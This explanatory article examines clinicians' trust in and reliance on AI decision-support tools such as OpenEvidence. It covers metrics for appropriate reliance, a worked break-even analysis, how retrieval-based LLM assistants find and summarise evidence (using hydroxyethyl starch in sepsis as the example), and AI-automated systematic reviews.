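# Trust in AI decision support in medicine when the clinician makes the final decision

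## What these systems do and what trusting one means

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient or question but leaves the decision to them. The first examples date from the 1970s. Since 2024, a new kind that answers typed questions in ordinary language has spread quickly through American medicine. Whether the advice helps a patient depends on how often the software is right and whether the clinician can tell good advice from bad.

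In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems which routine laboratory tests a patient should have every year after bariatric surgery, that is, surgery on the stomach or gut for weight loss. Suppose a family doctor asks the same question before seeing a patient who had part of her stomach removed three years ago and feels well. The study shows two systems' answers. Both recommend a blood count, a metabolic panel, and checks on iron, folate, vitamins B12 and D, calcium and parathyroid hormone, but they disagree about thiamine, zinc and copper. One recommends testing all three every year for everybody, on the ground that deficiencies often cause no symptoms. The other recommends testing thiamine only in patients with vomiting, poor intake or some other risk factor, and zinc and copper mainly in those who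 had a bypass or have unexplained symptoms. It cites Endotext, an online endocrinology textbook, which lists these tests as optional or prompted by symptoms. The two answers also give different testing schedules for the first two years, though each attributes its schedule to the same professional society.

The doctor now has options with reasons, and can order the three extra tests, leave them out, or read the society's guideline. Outside a study, though, the doctor would have seen only one of the two answers, with nothing on the screen to show that another system had answered the same question differently.

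### Alerts, image readers and LLM assistants

Alerts and risk scores run in the background of the electronic patient record and appear without the clinician asking for them. An alert applies a fixed rule, such as showing a warning when a doctor prescribes a drug that interacts with one already on the patient's list. A risk score gives the patient's probability of an outcome such as sepsis. It comes from a statistical model that has learned from past records which combinations of age, laboratory values and vital signs preceded that outcome. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, a 2025 review of 27 studies by Tun, Rahman and colleagues, covers systems including a calculator for blood transfusions and a model that recommended sepsis treatment in intensive care.

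An image reader analyses a scan, retinal photograph or tissue slide and returns a finding, such as a box around a suspected tumour or a grade of diabetic eye disease. Its neural network has learned from many images that specialists had labelled. Because the software performs the same task every time, a hospital can measure how often it is wrong, using images from the hospital's own patients if necessary.

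An assistant built on a large language model (LLM) takes whatever question the user asks. An LLM is an AI model trained on large amounts of text, first to predict how a passage continues and then to give answers that people judge useful. What it has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights, and a user cannot tell from them where a given statement came from. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from these passages and includes links. It can still misinterpret them. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, reports errors of interpretation alongside accurate citations.

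Some assistants respond only when asked a question, while others read the clinician's note on a visit and comment on it, for example by pointing out that a returning traveller has a fever but hasn't had a malaria test. Both kinds cover such a wide range of questions that a good record in one field, such as antibiotics, is little evidence of good advice in another, such as rare cancers.

Doctors can use a general-purpose LLM or one built for medicine. The best-known medical product in the United States is OpenEvidence, a free app from the company of the same name. In June 2026, Feng and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search on. In the study, 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system wrote each one. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 24.7 percentage points,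 while GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21.1 points, and the other two came out about even. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of those it contacted finished. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), using questions from a hospital's own ChatGPT system, had found the general-purpose models better. It is still unsettled which kind is better, and newer general-purpose models have since come out.

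### From MYCIN to OpenEvidence

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It used several hundred rules drawn up with specialists. Under one rule, roughly, if the patient has a primary blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*. Shortliffe expected doctors to reject advice they could not question, so a user could type WHY to see which rule lay behind a question from the program, or HOW to see the rules that had led to a conclusion. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues had eight experts judge proposed treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who or what had proposed them. The experts accepted 65% of MYCIN's proposals and 62.5% of those from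 the best of five Stanford faculty specialists.

MYCIN never entered routine care. It had no link to patient records, and a doctor had to enter each case by answering its questions one at a time. Hospitals and practices did adopt simpler tools, including reminders that combined a guideline with data from the patient's record. These reminders had modest effects. A Cochrane review of 28 studies, cited in *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare*, found a median improvement of 4.2% in how often staff followed the recommended process. Reference works also became available on computers. UpToDate, which dates from 1992, gives doctors articles by named specialists, and the doctor finds the relevant paragraph and applies it.

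LLM assistants took over that last step too, and their use grew very fast. The largest count comes from a paper that Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the paper, it covers 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who sent about 271 million questions to the LLM app OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. Physicians within ten years of graduation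 used the app most relative to their numbers.

These figures cover one company's product, and three of the paper's authors work for that company. *JAMA*'s publisher also licenses articles to the company, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a post on a French-language site about medical AI. The paper reports only on the product's use and did not examine whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients.

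The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), an independent survey of 1,692 US physicians in January and February, found that 72% had built at least one AI tool into their practice. Its headline figure of over 80% using AI at work is too high, because the 81% behind it includes 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered. 39% had built in a tool for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% had one for help with diagnosis. A 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career service for doctors, found that 45% used OpenEvidence, according to the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*.

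Research on the product has not kept pace. The systematic review of OpenEvidence found only 11 evaluations, several limited to narrow clinical areas. Most published tests of such tools cover diagnosis and exam questions, but doctors ask mainly about treatment.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the research on trust in machines takes its terms from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. In the clinic, this is the doctor's expectation that the system will serve its purpose. Reliance is behaviour, what the doctor does with the system's advice. Trustworthiness is whether the system, and perhaps the people who make and run it, deserves the doctor's trust.

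Lee and See held that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and that workload and the user's self-confidence also matter. A doctor with a full waiting room, for example, may order the zinc and copper tests without much believing in them, because ordering is quicker than looking the matter up. Lee and See also distinguished between trust based on how well a system performs, how it works, and what its makers built it for. The makers' purpose is a practical concern with OpenEvidence, which is free because advertisers, many of them drug companies, pay for it, though the company told the newspaper that advertisements accompany only 5% of physicians' questions.

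Some philosophers object that "trust" is the wrong word. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed. A person whose alarm clock fails is let down but has no cause for resentment. Joshua Hatherley applied this distinction to medicine in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020). He argued that an AI system can be reliable, and a doctor can rely on it, but it cannot be trustworthy because it has no goodwill or sense of obligation. He feared that if patients had to rely on machines for decisions about their care, trust between patients and clinicians would suffer.

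Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied in 2021 that this argument takes trust between people as the model for all trust. They proposed that trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring of whatever makes it trustworthy, which doesn't require the machine to have motives. Georg Starke and colleagues (2022) went further and argued that people may reasonably treat such a system as if it had intentions, and trust it on that basis.

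For most purposes, Ferrario and colleagues' account is more useful because it identifies something observable, a doctor who has stopped checking. Hatherley's point still applies to responsibility. When the advice is wrong and a patient is harmed, it makes no sense to blame the software, because the obligations belonged to the developer, the hospital and the doctor. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, add that trust has to be justified, so a clinician needs sufficient reason to believe that the system is trustworthy. Both sides could accept this condition.

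More trust is therefore not the goal. Tun and colleagues write that trust is valuable only when it is placed in something reliable, yet their review looks for ways to increase it. The factors they collect, such as transparency, training and usability, mostly make staff more willing to use a system. Of the 27 studies they reviewed, 16 were purely qualitative. Interviews can establish that a nurse trusts a sepsis score, but not that the nurse is right to trust it.

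In an invented set of 100 cases, suppose the doctor and the system are both right in 74, only the system is right in 16, only the doctor is right in 6, and neither is right in 4. The doctor alone gets 80 right and the system alone gets 90. A doctor who always follows the system also gets 90, but mistreats six patients they would have treated correctly on their own. To reach 96, the doctor must follow the system in the 16 cases and overrule it in the 6. Raising trust equally across all cases cannot achieve this, because it pushes the doctor towards the system in both groups. Where a system is weaker than the doctor, for instance on patients unlike those in its training data, more trust makes care worse.

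Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can lead to overreliance. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described two forms of this bias after experiments with simulated flight tasks. People acted on wrong prompts even when other instruments contradicted them, and they missed events when no prompt appeared. Similarly, a clinician might miss a patient's deterioration when a sepsis alert fails to go off.

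### Relying on what one cannot check

Medicine could not function if doctors acted only on advice they could check. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, explains why. Its main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it. Each had good reason to believe that the others had good reasons for their claims. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because a person who insisted on checking everything would have fewer and less well-founded beliefs.

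A doctor's position is much the same. The doctor who prescribes a statin has not seen the trial data, could not rerun the analysis, and did not take part in the guideline panel's vote. Doctors also don't always know why a treatment works. The philosopher Alex John London notes that they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and he argues that medicine should require evidence that AI works, as it does for drugs. His critics, whom Mattioli and Pelillo side with, reply that accuracy cannot justify trust without some account of the reasons for the advice and of who is accountable. But neither side assumes that doctors verify everything themselves, so a doctor's inability to see how an AI system reaches its advice is not by itself a reason to refuse that advice.

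Doctors have different indirect evidence for trusting a colleague than for trusting an LLM. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that believing an expert means relying on the expert's character: honesty, competence, careful work and a fair sense of one's own limits. Doctors can judge these in a colleague. They have seen whether a cardiologist's earlier advice turned out well, they can hear hesitation on the telephone, and they know that she could lose her licence. An LLM has no licence and no reputation of its own to protect. Its maker has a reputation to protect but has never seen the answer in question.

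Published sources also have many readers, so a mistake in a guideline has a fair chance of being noticed. An LLM writes its answer for one doctor, who may be the only person to read it. For *OpenEvidence*, a librarians' review of the app of that name, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) entered the same query about cervical screening in April and again in May 2026, using the app's function for longer reports. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. UpToDate's article on the subject had 74, and it listed its authors and their disclosures, which OpenEvidence did not.

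Doctors also learn over time how far to rely on a source, but software can change without their noticing, leaving that experience out of date. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026, because the company gave no version number. Judging how far to rely on a source is hardest for the many questions that doctors ask outside their own field. An emergency physician with a question about a rare skin disease depends on the knowledge of a dermatologist or an app and would struggle to notice a mistake by either, although the dermatologist can ask to see the rash.

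## How well-placed reliance is measured

To measure whether clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice, researchers need to know what each clinician would have decided without it. The standard experiment therefore asks the clinician to diagnose each case before and after seeing the system's advice. Psychologists developed this procedure to study how people take advice from each other. The researchers already know the correct diagnosis, so they can mark the first answer, the advice and the final answer as right or wrong.

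Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, ran this experiment with 223 dermatologists in the summer of 2023. Each dermatologist placed 24 photographs of skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant. The researchers set the advice themselves, making it right for 19 photographs and wrong for 5, and told the participants that the AI was 80% accurate. The experiment produced 5,352 decisions:

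| First answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

### Two fractions

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two fractions to summarise such results. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer, among those where the clinician was initially wrong and the AI was right. The dermatologists switched in 139 of 1,384 such cases, or 10%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the clinician kept their answer, among cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. The dermatologists did so in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%. With perfectly placed reliance, both fractions would be 100%. They exclude cases where the clinician and the AI agreed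 from the start, because a final answer that matches the advice is then no evidence that the advice influenced it.

The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, though they would have reached 79% by copying the advice every time. The scoring may explain part of this, because the researchers counted slider positions near the middle as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "benign" to undecided on a cancer got no credit. But the participants did make little use of the advice, moving the slider on average only about a tenth of the way towards it.

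A simple agreement rate would have hidden this. The dermatologists' final answers and the AI's were both right or both wrong in 3,611 cases, or 67%, but that figure would overstate reliance, because in all but 221 of those cases the same was true before the dermatologist saw the advice. An agreement rate also doesn't show which advice people followed. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right in seven of ten yes-or-no cases and a person who follows it in seven. The person gets all ten right if those are the seven where the AI is right, but only four if they include all three of the AI's errors.

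Combining the two fractions into a single score loses information too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the explanations made people follow the advice somewhat more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. That change raises the score whenever an experiment contains more right advice than wrong. Reporting the fractions separately shows when one improves while the other worsens. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

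### What physicians say about advice and what they do with it

Clinicians' answers about whether they trust a system can be misleading, although asking them is much easier than measuring their reliance. An experiment that predates LLM assistants showed this. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with short case histories. Each X-ray came with a proposed diagnosis, and six of the eight were accurate. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

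The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI. Yet the label had no detectable effect on how often they reached the right diagnosis, whether the advice was good or bad. Bad advice led to many wrong diagnoses under either label. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice.

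These figures are not strictly rates of overreliance, because the advice appeared together with the X-ray and nobody recorded a first answer. Some of those physicians might have made the same mistake unaided. Without first answers, we also can't calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' fractions from the study. The ratings also differed in a 2023 follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. All the advice in that study was correct, and physicians rated it higher when it carried the AI label.

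Later studies have found a weak link between trust scores and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's recommendation. Among the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice.

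More trust does not mean better-placed reliance. Dermatologists with higher trust scores accepted more of the right advice but resisted less of the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among lay people judging whether hotel reviews were fake.

### When a clinician and an AI do better than the AI alone

Suppose a clinician has to decide whether a lesion is malignant. The clinician is right with probability p = 0.75 and the AI with probability q = 0.90. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the clinician is right or wrong. Of 1,000 cases, on average, both are right in 675, only the AI in 225, only the clinician in 75, and neither in 25.

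They disagree in 300 cases. The probability that the AI is right when they disagree is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)] = 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 0.75.

A clinician who knows nothing more than that the AI disagrees should therefore expect the AI to be right three times out of four.

Now let a be the clinician's relative AI reliance, the share of right advice accepted in these disagreements, and r the relative self-reliance, the share of wrong advice resisted. If the clinician keeps every answer that the AI shares, the final accuracy is

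0.675 + 0.225a + 0.075r.

The AI alone scores 0.675 + 0.225 = 0.90. To beat it, the clinician must gain more by resisting wrong advice, which adds 0.075r, than they lose by rejecting right advice, which costs 0.225(1 − a). Dividing both by 0.075 gives the break-even condition:

r > 3(1 − a).

The 3 is there because the AI is right in three disagreements for every one in which the clinician is right. To beat the AI, a clinician must catch more than three percentage points of the wrong advice for each percentage point of right advice they reject. A clinician who rejects 10% of the right advice has to catch more than 30% of the wrong advice, and one who rejects a third of the right advice cannot beat the AI even by catching all the wrong advice.

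| What the clinician does | a | r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 0 | 1 | 75.0% |
| Relies on it as the dermatologists did | 0.10 | 0.86 | 76.2% |
| Tosses a coin at each disagreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 82.5% |
| Always follows it | 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Accepts most right advice, catches most errors | 0.90 | 0.60 | 92.3% |
| Makes the right choice every time | 1 | 1 | 97.5% |

Improving on the clinician's own 75% is easy by comparison, since even a coin toss does it. A trial that compares doctors with and without an AI can therefore report a clear benefit even when the doctors' final decisions were less accurate than the AI's own answers.

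A clinician who cannot tell right advice from wrong accepts both at the same rate, s. Then a = s and r = 1 − s, and accuracy is 0.75 + 0.15s. Accuracy is highest, at 90%, when s = 1, so this clinician does best by always following the AI. Schemmer and colleagues make the same point more generally. If an AI's errors show no pattern that a person could recognise, the person should follow either the AI or their own judgement, whichever is more accurate on average.

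The maximum of 97.5% excludes only the cases that both the clinician and the AI get wrong. To reach it, the clinician would have to know who was right in every disagreement, which may be impossible with the information at hand. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore compare people with the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's. If the only information available is the two yes-or-no answers, that best result is 90%, and a clinician who scores 90% has made no mistake in relying on the AI.

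To do better, the clinician needs to know something about the particular case. If the clinician's and the AI's errors are independent, overruling the AI makes sense when the clinician's chance of being right on this lesion is above 90%. A dermatologist who is right 75% of the time overall may well exceed 90% on a type of lesion they see every week, but this helps only if they can recognise those lesions.

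### Shared errors and unequal harms

Assuming that the clinician and the AI err independently is optimistic, because a blurred photograph or an unusual presentation is hard for both. Suppose each is as accurate as before, but both are wrong in 60 of the 1,000 cases instead of 25. The AI alone is then right in 190 cases and the clinician alone in only 40. The multiplier in the break-even condition rises from 3 to 4.75, the clinician has to accept more than 79% of the right advice to have any chance of beating the AI, and the maximum accuracy falls to 94%. If the clinician shares all of the AI's 100 errors, they can't correct any of them, and overruling the AI can only do harm. If the two never err on the same case, the multiplier falls to 2.5 and the maximum accuracy rises to 100%.

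In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the human and the AI were both wrong in 10.2% of cases, compared with about 7.5% if their errors had been independent. The researchers chose which photographs the AI would get wrong at random, regardless of difficulty, so the overlap was partly due to chance. A real system could share more or fewer errors with doctors. A hospital should check this by having its doctors and the AI judge the same past cases before it assumes that a doctor's review will catch the AI's mistakes.

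The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed melanoma does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose that half of 2,000 lesions are malignant, and that the clinician and the AI are each as accurate on malignant lesions as on benign ones. A clinician who always follows the AI misses 100 cancers and orders 100 unnecessary biopsies. One who orders a biopsy whenever either of them suspects cancer misses only 25 cancers but orders 325 unnecessary biopsies. Accuracy drops from 90% to 82.5%, but if a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, total harm falls by almost half.

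The cautious clinician's two fractions are both 0.50, the same as those of the clinician who tosses a coin at each disagreement and misses 175 cancers. Their accuracy is also the same. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a score that weights following wrong advice differently from rejecting right advice, but it would not distinguish the two clinicians, because they make each mistake at the same rate. Reporting the fractions separately for malignant and benign lesions would distinguish them. The cautious clinician rejects all of the AI's wrong reassurance about malignant lesions but none of its false alarms about benign ones.

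### What the measures need

Both fractions depend on a known right answer. For a skin lesion, a pathologist can provide one by examining the tissue. But competent doctors may disagree about whether a well patient needs a yearly zinc test three years after stomach surgery. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for AI systems whose output has no fixed right answer. Most questions put to LLM assistants are of this kind.

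AI assistants' answers also come in several parts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the usual experiment suits models that predict a single label, which a person can accept or reject. A doctor can accept only part of an assistant's answer, for example by ordering the blood count it recommends but not the zinc. Researchers can address this by scoring smaller units of the answer. A study of dermatologists and citations, described in the section on what a clinician can check, does so using the same two fractions.

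Recording a first answer can change the behaviour under study. After committing to an answer, people may think harder about the case or stick to what they said, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered relative AI reliance in their experiment. The procedure also differs from much of ordinary practice, where doctors often open an app because they have no answer yet. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a procedure with two or more steps. Twenty of the 22 also relied on lay participants, so their figures are a poor guide to what clinicians do.

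Finally, measuring the fractions requires many disagreements between clinician and AI, and the most important kind is rare. In the worked example, only 75 of 1,000 cases test whether the clinician can resist wrong advice, so collecting 100 such cases takes about 1,330 in total. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, it takes more than 13,000. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study met fewer than three such cases each on average, enough for a group result but far too few to show which individuals rely on the AI too much. Small samples can also make reliance look successful by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated that if an AI is right in seven of ten cases, a person who follows seven of its ten recommendations at random will be more accurate than the AI 18% of the time.

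Researchers get around the shortage of AI errors by including more cases that the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86% accurate but chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. People who see an adviser fail that often may grow warier than they would be with the real system, so relative self-reliance may be higher in such an experiment than in a clinic where the AI is nearly always right and the doctor has stopped expecting mistakes.

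## How the machine finds and condenses medical research

How often an LLM assistant is wrong, and in what way, depends largely on which studies its software finds and how the model interprets them. Doctors want the help because they cannot keep up with the research. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, and a systematic review collects and weighs all the studies on one question. *Seventy-five trials and eleven systematic reviews a day* (2010) is named after the number published at the time. Some ten years later, the figures were about 140 trials and 80 reviews a day, according to Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) in *Trial Files*. *The role of reviewers in the era of systematic reviews and meta-analysis* reports 38,449 reviews in 2022, or about 105 a day. PubMed, the US government's free index of biomedical papers, added 1.57 million new papers of all kinds in 2023,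 according to Mac Sweeney (2026) in *The challenge of staying up-to-date in critical care*.

Reading one day's 140 trials at fifteen minutes each would take 35 hours. Primary care physicians in one Massachusetts health system already worked 61.8 hours a week in 2021, according to I.M. Matters' *PCPs average over 60 hours a week caring for patients* (2025). Someone has to find the very few trials that matter to any one doctor.

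Looking things up when a question arises is only a partial solution, because doctors don't ask about evidence they don't know exists. Mac Sweeney cites hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that intensive care doctors used to give by drip to raise blood pressure. Two trials from 2012, 6S and CHEST, found that it did harm, yet many doctors kept using it until regulators stepped in. In 6S, about 800 patients with severe sepsis received either starch or a salt solution. Within 90 days, 51% of the starch group had died, compared with 43% of the salt solution group. CHEST covered 7,000 intensive care patients of many kinds and found no clear difference in deaths, but 7.0% of the starch group needed dialysis or a similar treatment, compared with 5.8% of the comparison group.

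### From a typed question to a cited answer

Suppose a doctor types, "Septic, low BP, creatinine rising, ok to give Voluven?" Voluven is a brand of hydroxyethyl starch, and rising creatinine means the kidneys are working less well. The answer is no, and current assistants should get this right because guidelines have advised against starch in sepsis since 2012. Companies keep the details of their designs private, but most such systems work in roughly six steps. Because the answer to this question is settled, it is easy to see how each step could go wrong.

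**Rewriting the question.** An LLM turns the doctor's shorthand into one or more search queries. It should replace the brand name with "hydroxyethyl starch", add synonyms, and keep the mention of sepsis. If it leaves out sepsis, the search may return FLASH, a 2020 French trial of starch versus saline in 775 patients having major abdominal surgery. FLASH is good research and found no significant difference in deaths and major complications, but its patients were quite unlike this one.

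**Searching an index.** The software runs the queries against an index, a store of documents that the company has collected in advance and cut into short passages. Keyword search looks for matching words. Vector search converts the query and every passage into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the query's list q with each passage's list d:

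similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Many systems combine the two methods.

Neither method can find a trial that is missing from the index, and indexes differ greatly. *Systematic reviews in Trip over 550000* (2024), a blog post by the clinical evidence search engine Trip Database, compares title searches for "zinc", one of the tests on which the two systems disagreed in the bariatric example. The searches found 528 systematic reviews in Trip, 286 in PubMed, and 19 in the Cochrane Library, which mainly holds Cochrane's own reviews. In the starch example, if the index lacked 6S, the system would be left with CHEST and little sign that starch raises the risk of death in sepsis.

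**Ranking the passages.** A search can return hundreds of passages, and the software passes only the highest-ranked ones to the model that writes the answer. Often a second model scores each passage against the question. A high score means the passage is on topic, but it may still be wrong or out of date. The 2008 guideline of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of specialist societies, accepted artificial colloids, a group of fluids that includes starch, as an alternative to salt solutions. The 2012 edition recommended against starch. Both editions address the doctor's question in similar language, so the older one may rank higher unless the software favours recent documents.

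Developers can also favour certain journals or types of study, but this can cause other mistakes. Fierce Pharma's *Nature retracts provocative PD-1 study* describes the retraction of a randomised trial from a single hospital in China, published in *Nature Medicine*, that linked survival in lung cancer to the time of day patients received immunotherapy. Before the retraction, one analyst called the trial "hypothesis-generating" but thought its design and the size of the effect gave it weight. A ranking rule that favours randomised trials in prominent journals would have placed it near the top.

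**Checking whether the passages suffice.** A careful system then checks whether the passages answer the question, and searches again or declines to answer if they don't. Weak evidence can pass this check if it seems to answer the doctor's question. For example, CRYSTMAS, a 2012 trial funded by a starch manufacturer, gave starch or saline to 196 patients with severe sepsis and concluded that patients on starch needed less fluid and had no more adverse events. With about 98 patients in each group, however, the margin of error on the difference in deaths is about 14 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed the 8-point difference in 6S.

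No good study exists for some clinical questions. A physician who reviewed answers for *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found OpenEvidence most helpful when there was published literature on the question.

The model writes its answer from the selected passages, and usually also from what it learned in training. When its sources conflict, it has to explain the conflict or follow one of them. For example, European regulators moved to suspend starch solutions in 2018, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration left them on the market and in 2021 strengthened the warnings about death, kidney injury and bleeding. An answer that presents either position as universal misleads some readers.

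Models also make mistakes when they condense a single source. Zorcic and colleagues used OpenAI's models to summarise trials for a newsletter. The software read only abstracts, since most of the full papers were behind paywalls. Early summaries gave the right number of patients in 85.4% of cases when the models had detailed instructions, compared with 44.8% when they had a one-line request. In autumn 2025, the newsletter used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A later check of 30 summaries from that period found that two misreported the comparison treatment and one misreported the number of patients. The comparison treatment is crucial for starch, because a trial against another artificial colloid can't show whether starch is worse than a salt solution.

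**Attaching citations.** In some systems the model marks the source passage for each sentence, and in others a separate program matches sentences to passages afterwards. Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 references from that app and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether the references supported the claims.

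A genuine reference can still lead to a discredited paper. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, published many studies favourable to starch before journals retracted a large number of them for misconduct. In 2013, Ryan Zarychanski and colleagues pooled the trials of starch in critically ill patients. With seven of Boldt's trials included, the risk of death on starch was 1.07 times the risk on other fluids, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.14. Without them it was 1.09 times, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.17. The seven trials contributed only 590 of 10,880 patients, but leaving them out made the increase in deaths statistically significant. They were earlier work that journals had not yet retracted, so software that compares its links with a list of retractions would not have flagged them.

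A journal may also replace a retracted paper with a corrected version. In 2023 *The BMJ* retracted a study on which patients doctors should investigate for cancer after unexpected weight loss, and published a corrected version under the same title, according to BMJ Group (2025). An index that has not been updated since then will still return the retracted version.

Small error rates compound over six steps. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only 0.97⁶ = 83% of the time. In practice, a later step can correct an earlier error, for example when the model detects that all the passages it retrieved concern surgery and searches again.

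### How a systematic review differs

In a systematic review, the reviewers write down their question, databases, search terms and criteria for including studies before they see the results. Two people usually screen the studies independently. The reviewers then rate the certainty of the evidence, often with a scheme called GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high certainty and evidence from observational studies as low. The reviewers lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, have conflicting results, are too small, or concern different patients from those in the question, or if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. Under GRADE, a reviewer would mark CRYSTMAS down for its size. If the question were about a patient with sepsis, the reviewer would also mark FLASH down because its patients were having surgery.

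An LLM assistant creates its search when it receives a question, and it seldom shows the doctor its search terms or the studies it left out. It may also search differently when given the same question again, as OpenEvidence apparently did when librarians repeated a query about cervical screening.

Reviews that follow fixed methods can still disagree. A 2018 Cochrane review found that starch probably makes little or no difference to deaths in critically ill patients. Zarychanski and colleagues had found otherwise, though both reviews found that more patients on starch needed dialysis. A reader can compare the two lists of trials to work out why the results differ, but an assistant's answer doesn't provide such a list.

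A systematic review takes between six months and well over a year and can cost more than $100,000, according to *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (2026). The paper cites an analysis of lung cancer research in which comprehensive, up-to-date reviews covered only 10 to 17% of the relevant treatment comparisons. So for many questions, the doctor's alternative to an AI answer is an old review or no review at all.

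### Systematic reviews made by AI

LLMs can also carry out systematic reviews themselves. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Christian Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to screen studies and o3-mini to extract data. It kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers, and rejected ineligible ones about as well as they did. It extracted data correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for humans.

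The researchers then had otto-SR reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It completed in two days what they estimated to be 12 years of human work. In the typical review, it wrongly excluded no studies and found two eligible ones that the original authors had probably missed. After the updates, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

The comparisons with humans covered screening and data extraction, but not grading the certainty of the evidence, which takes more judgement. Finding studies may also be harder than screening them, and screening can't recover studies that the search missed. In a 2025 paper on TrialMind, a system built on the older GPT-4, Zifeng Wang and colleagues reported that its searches found 71 to 83% of the studies included in published reviews.

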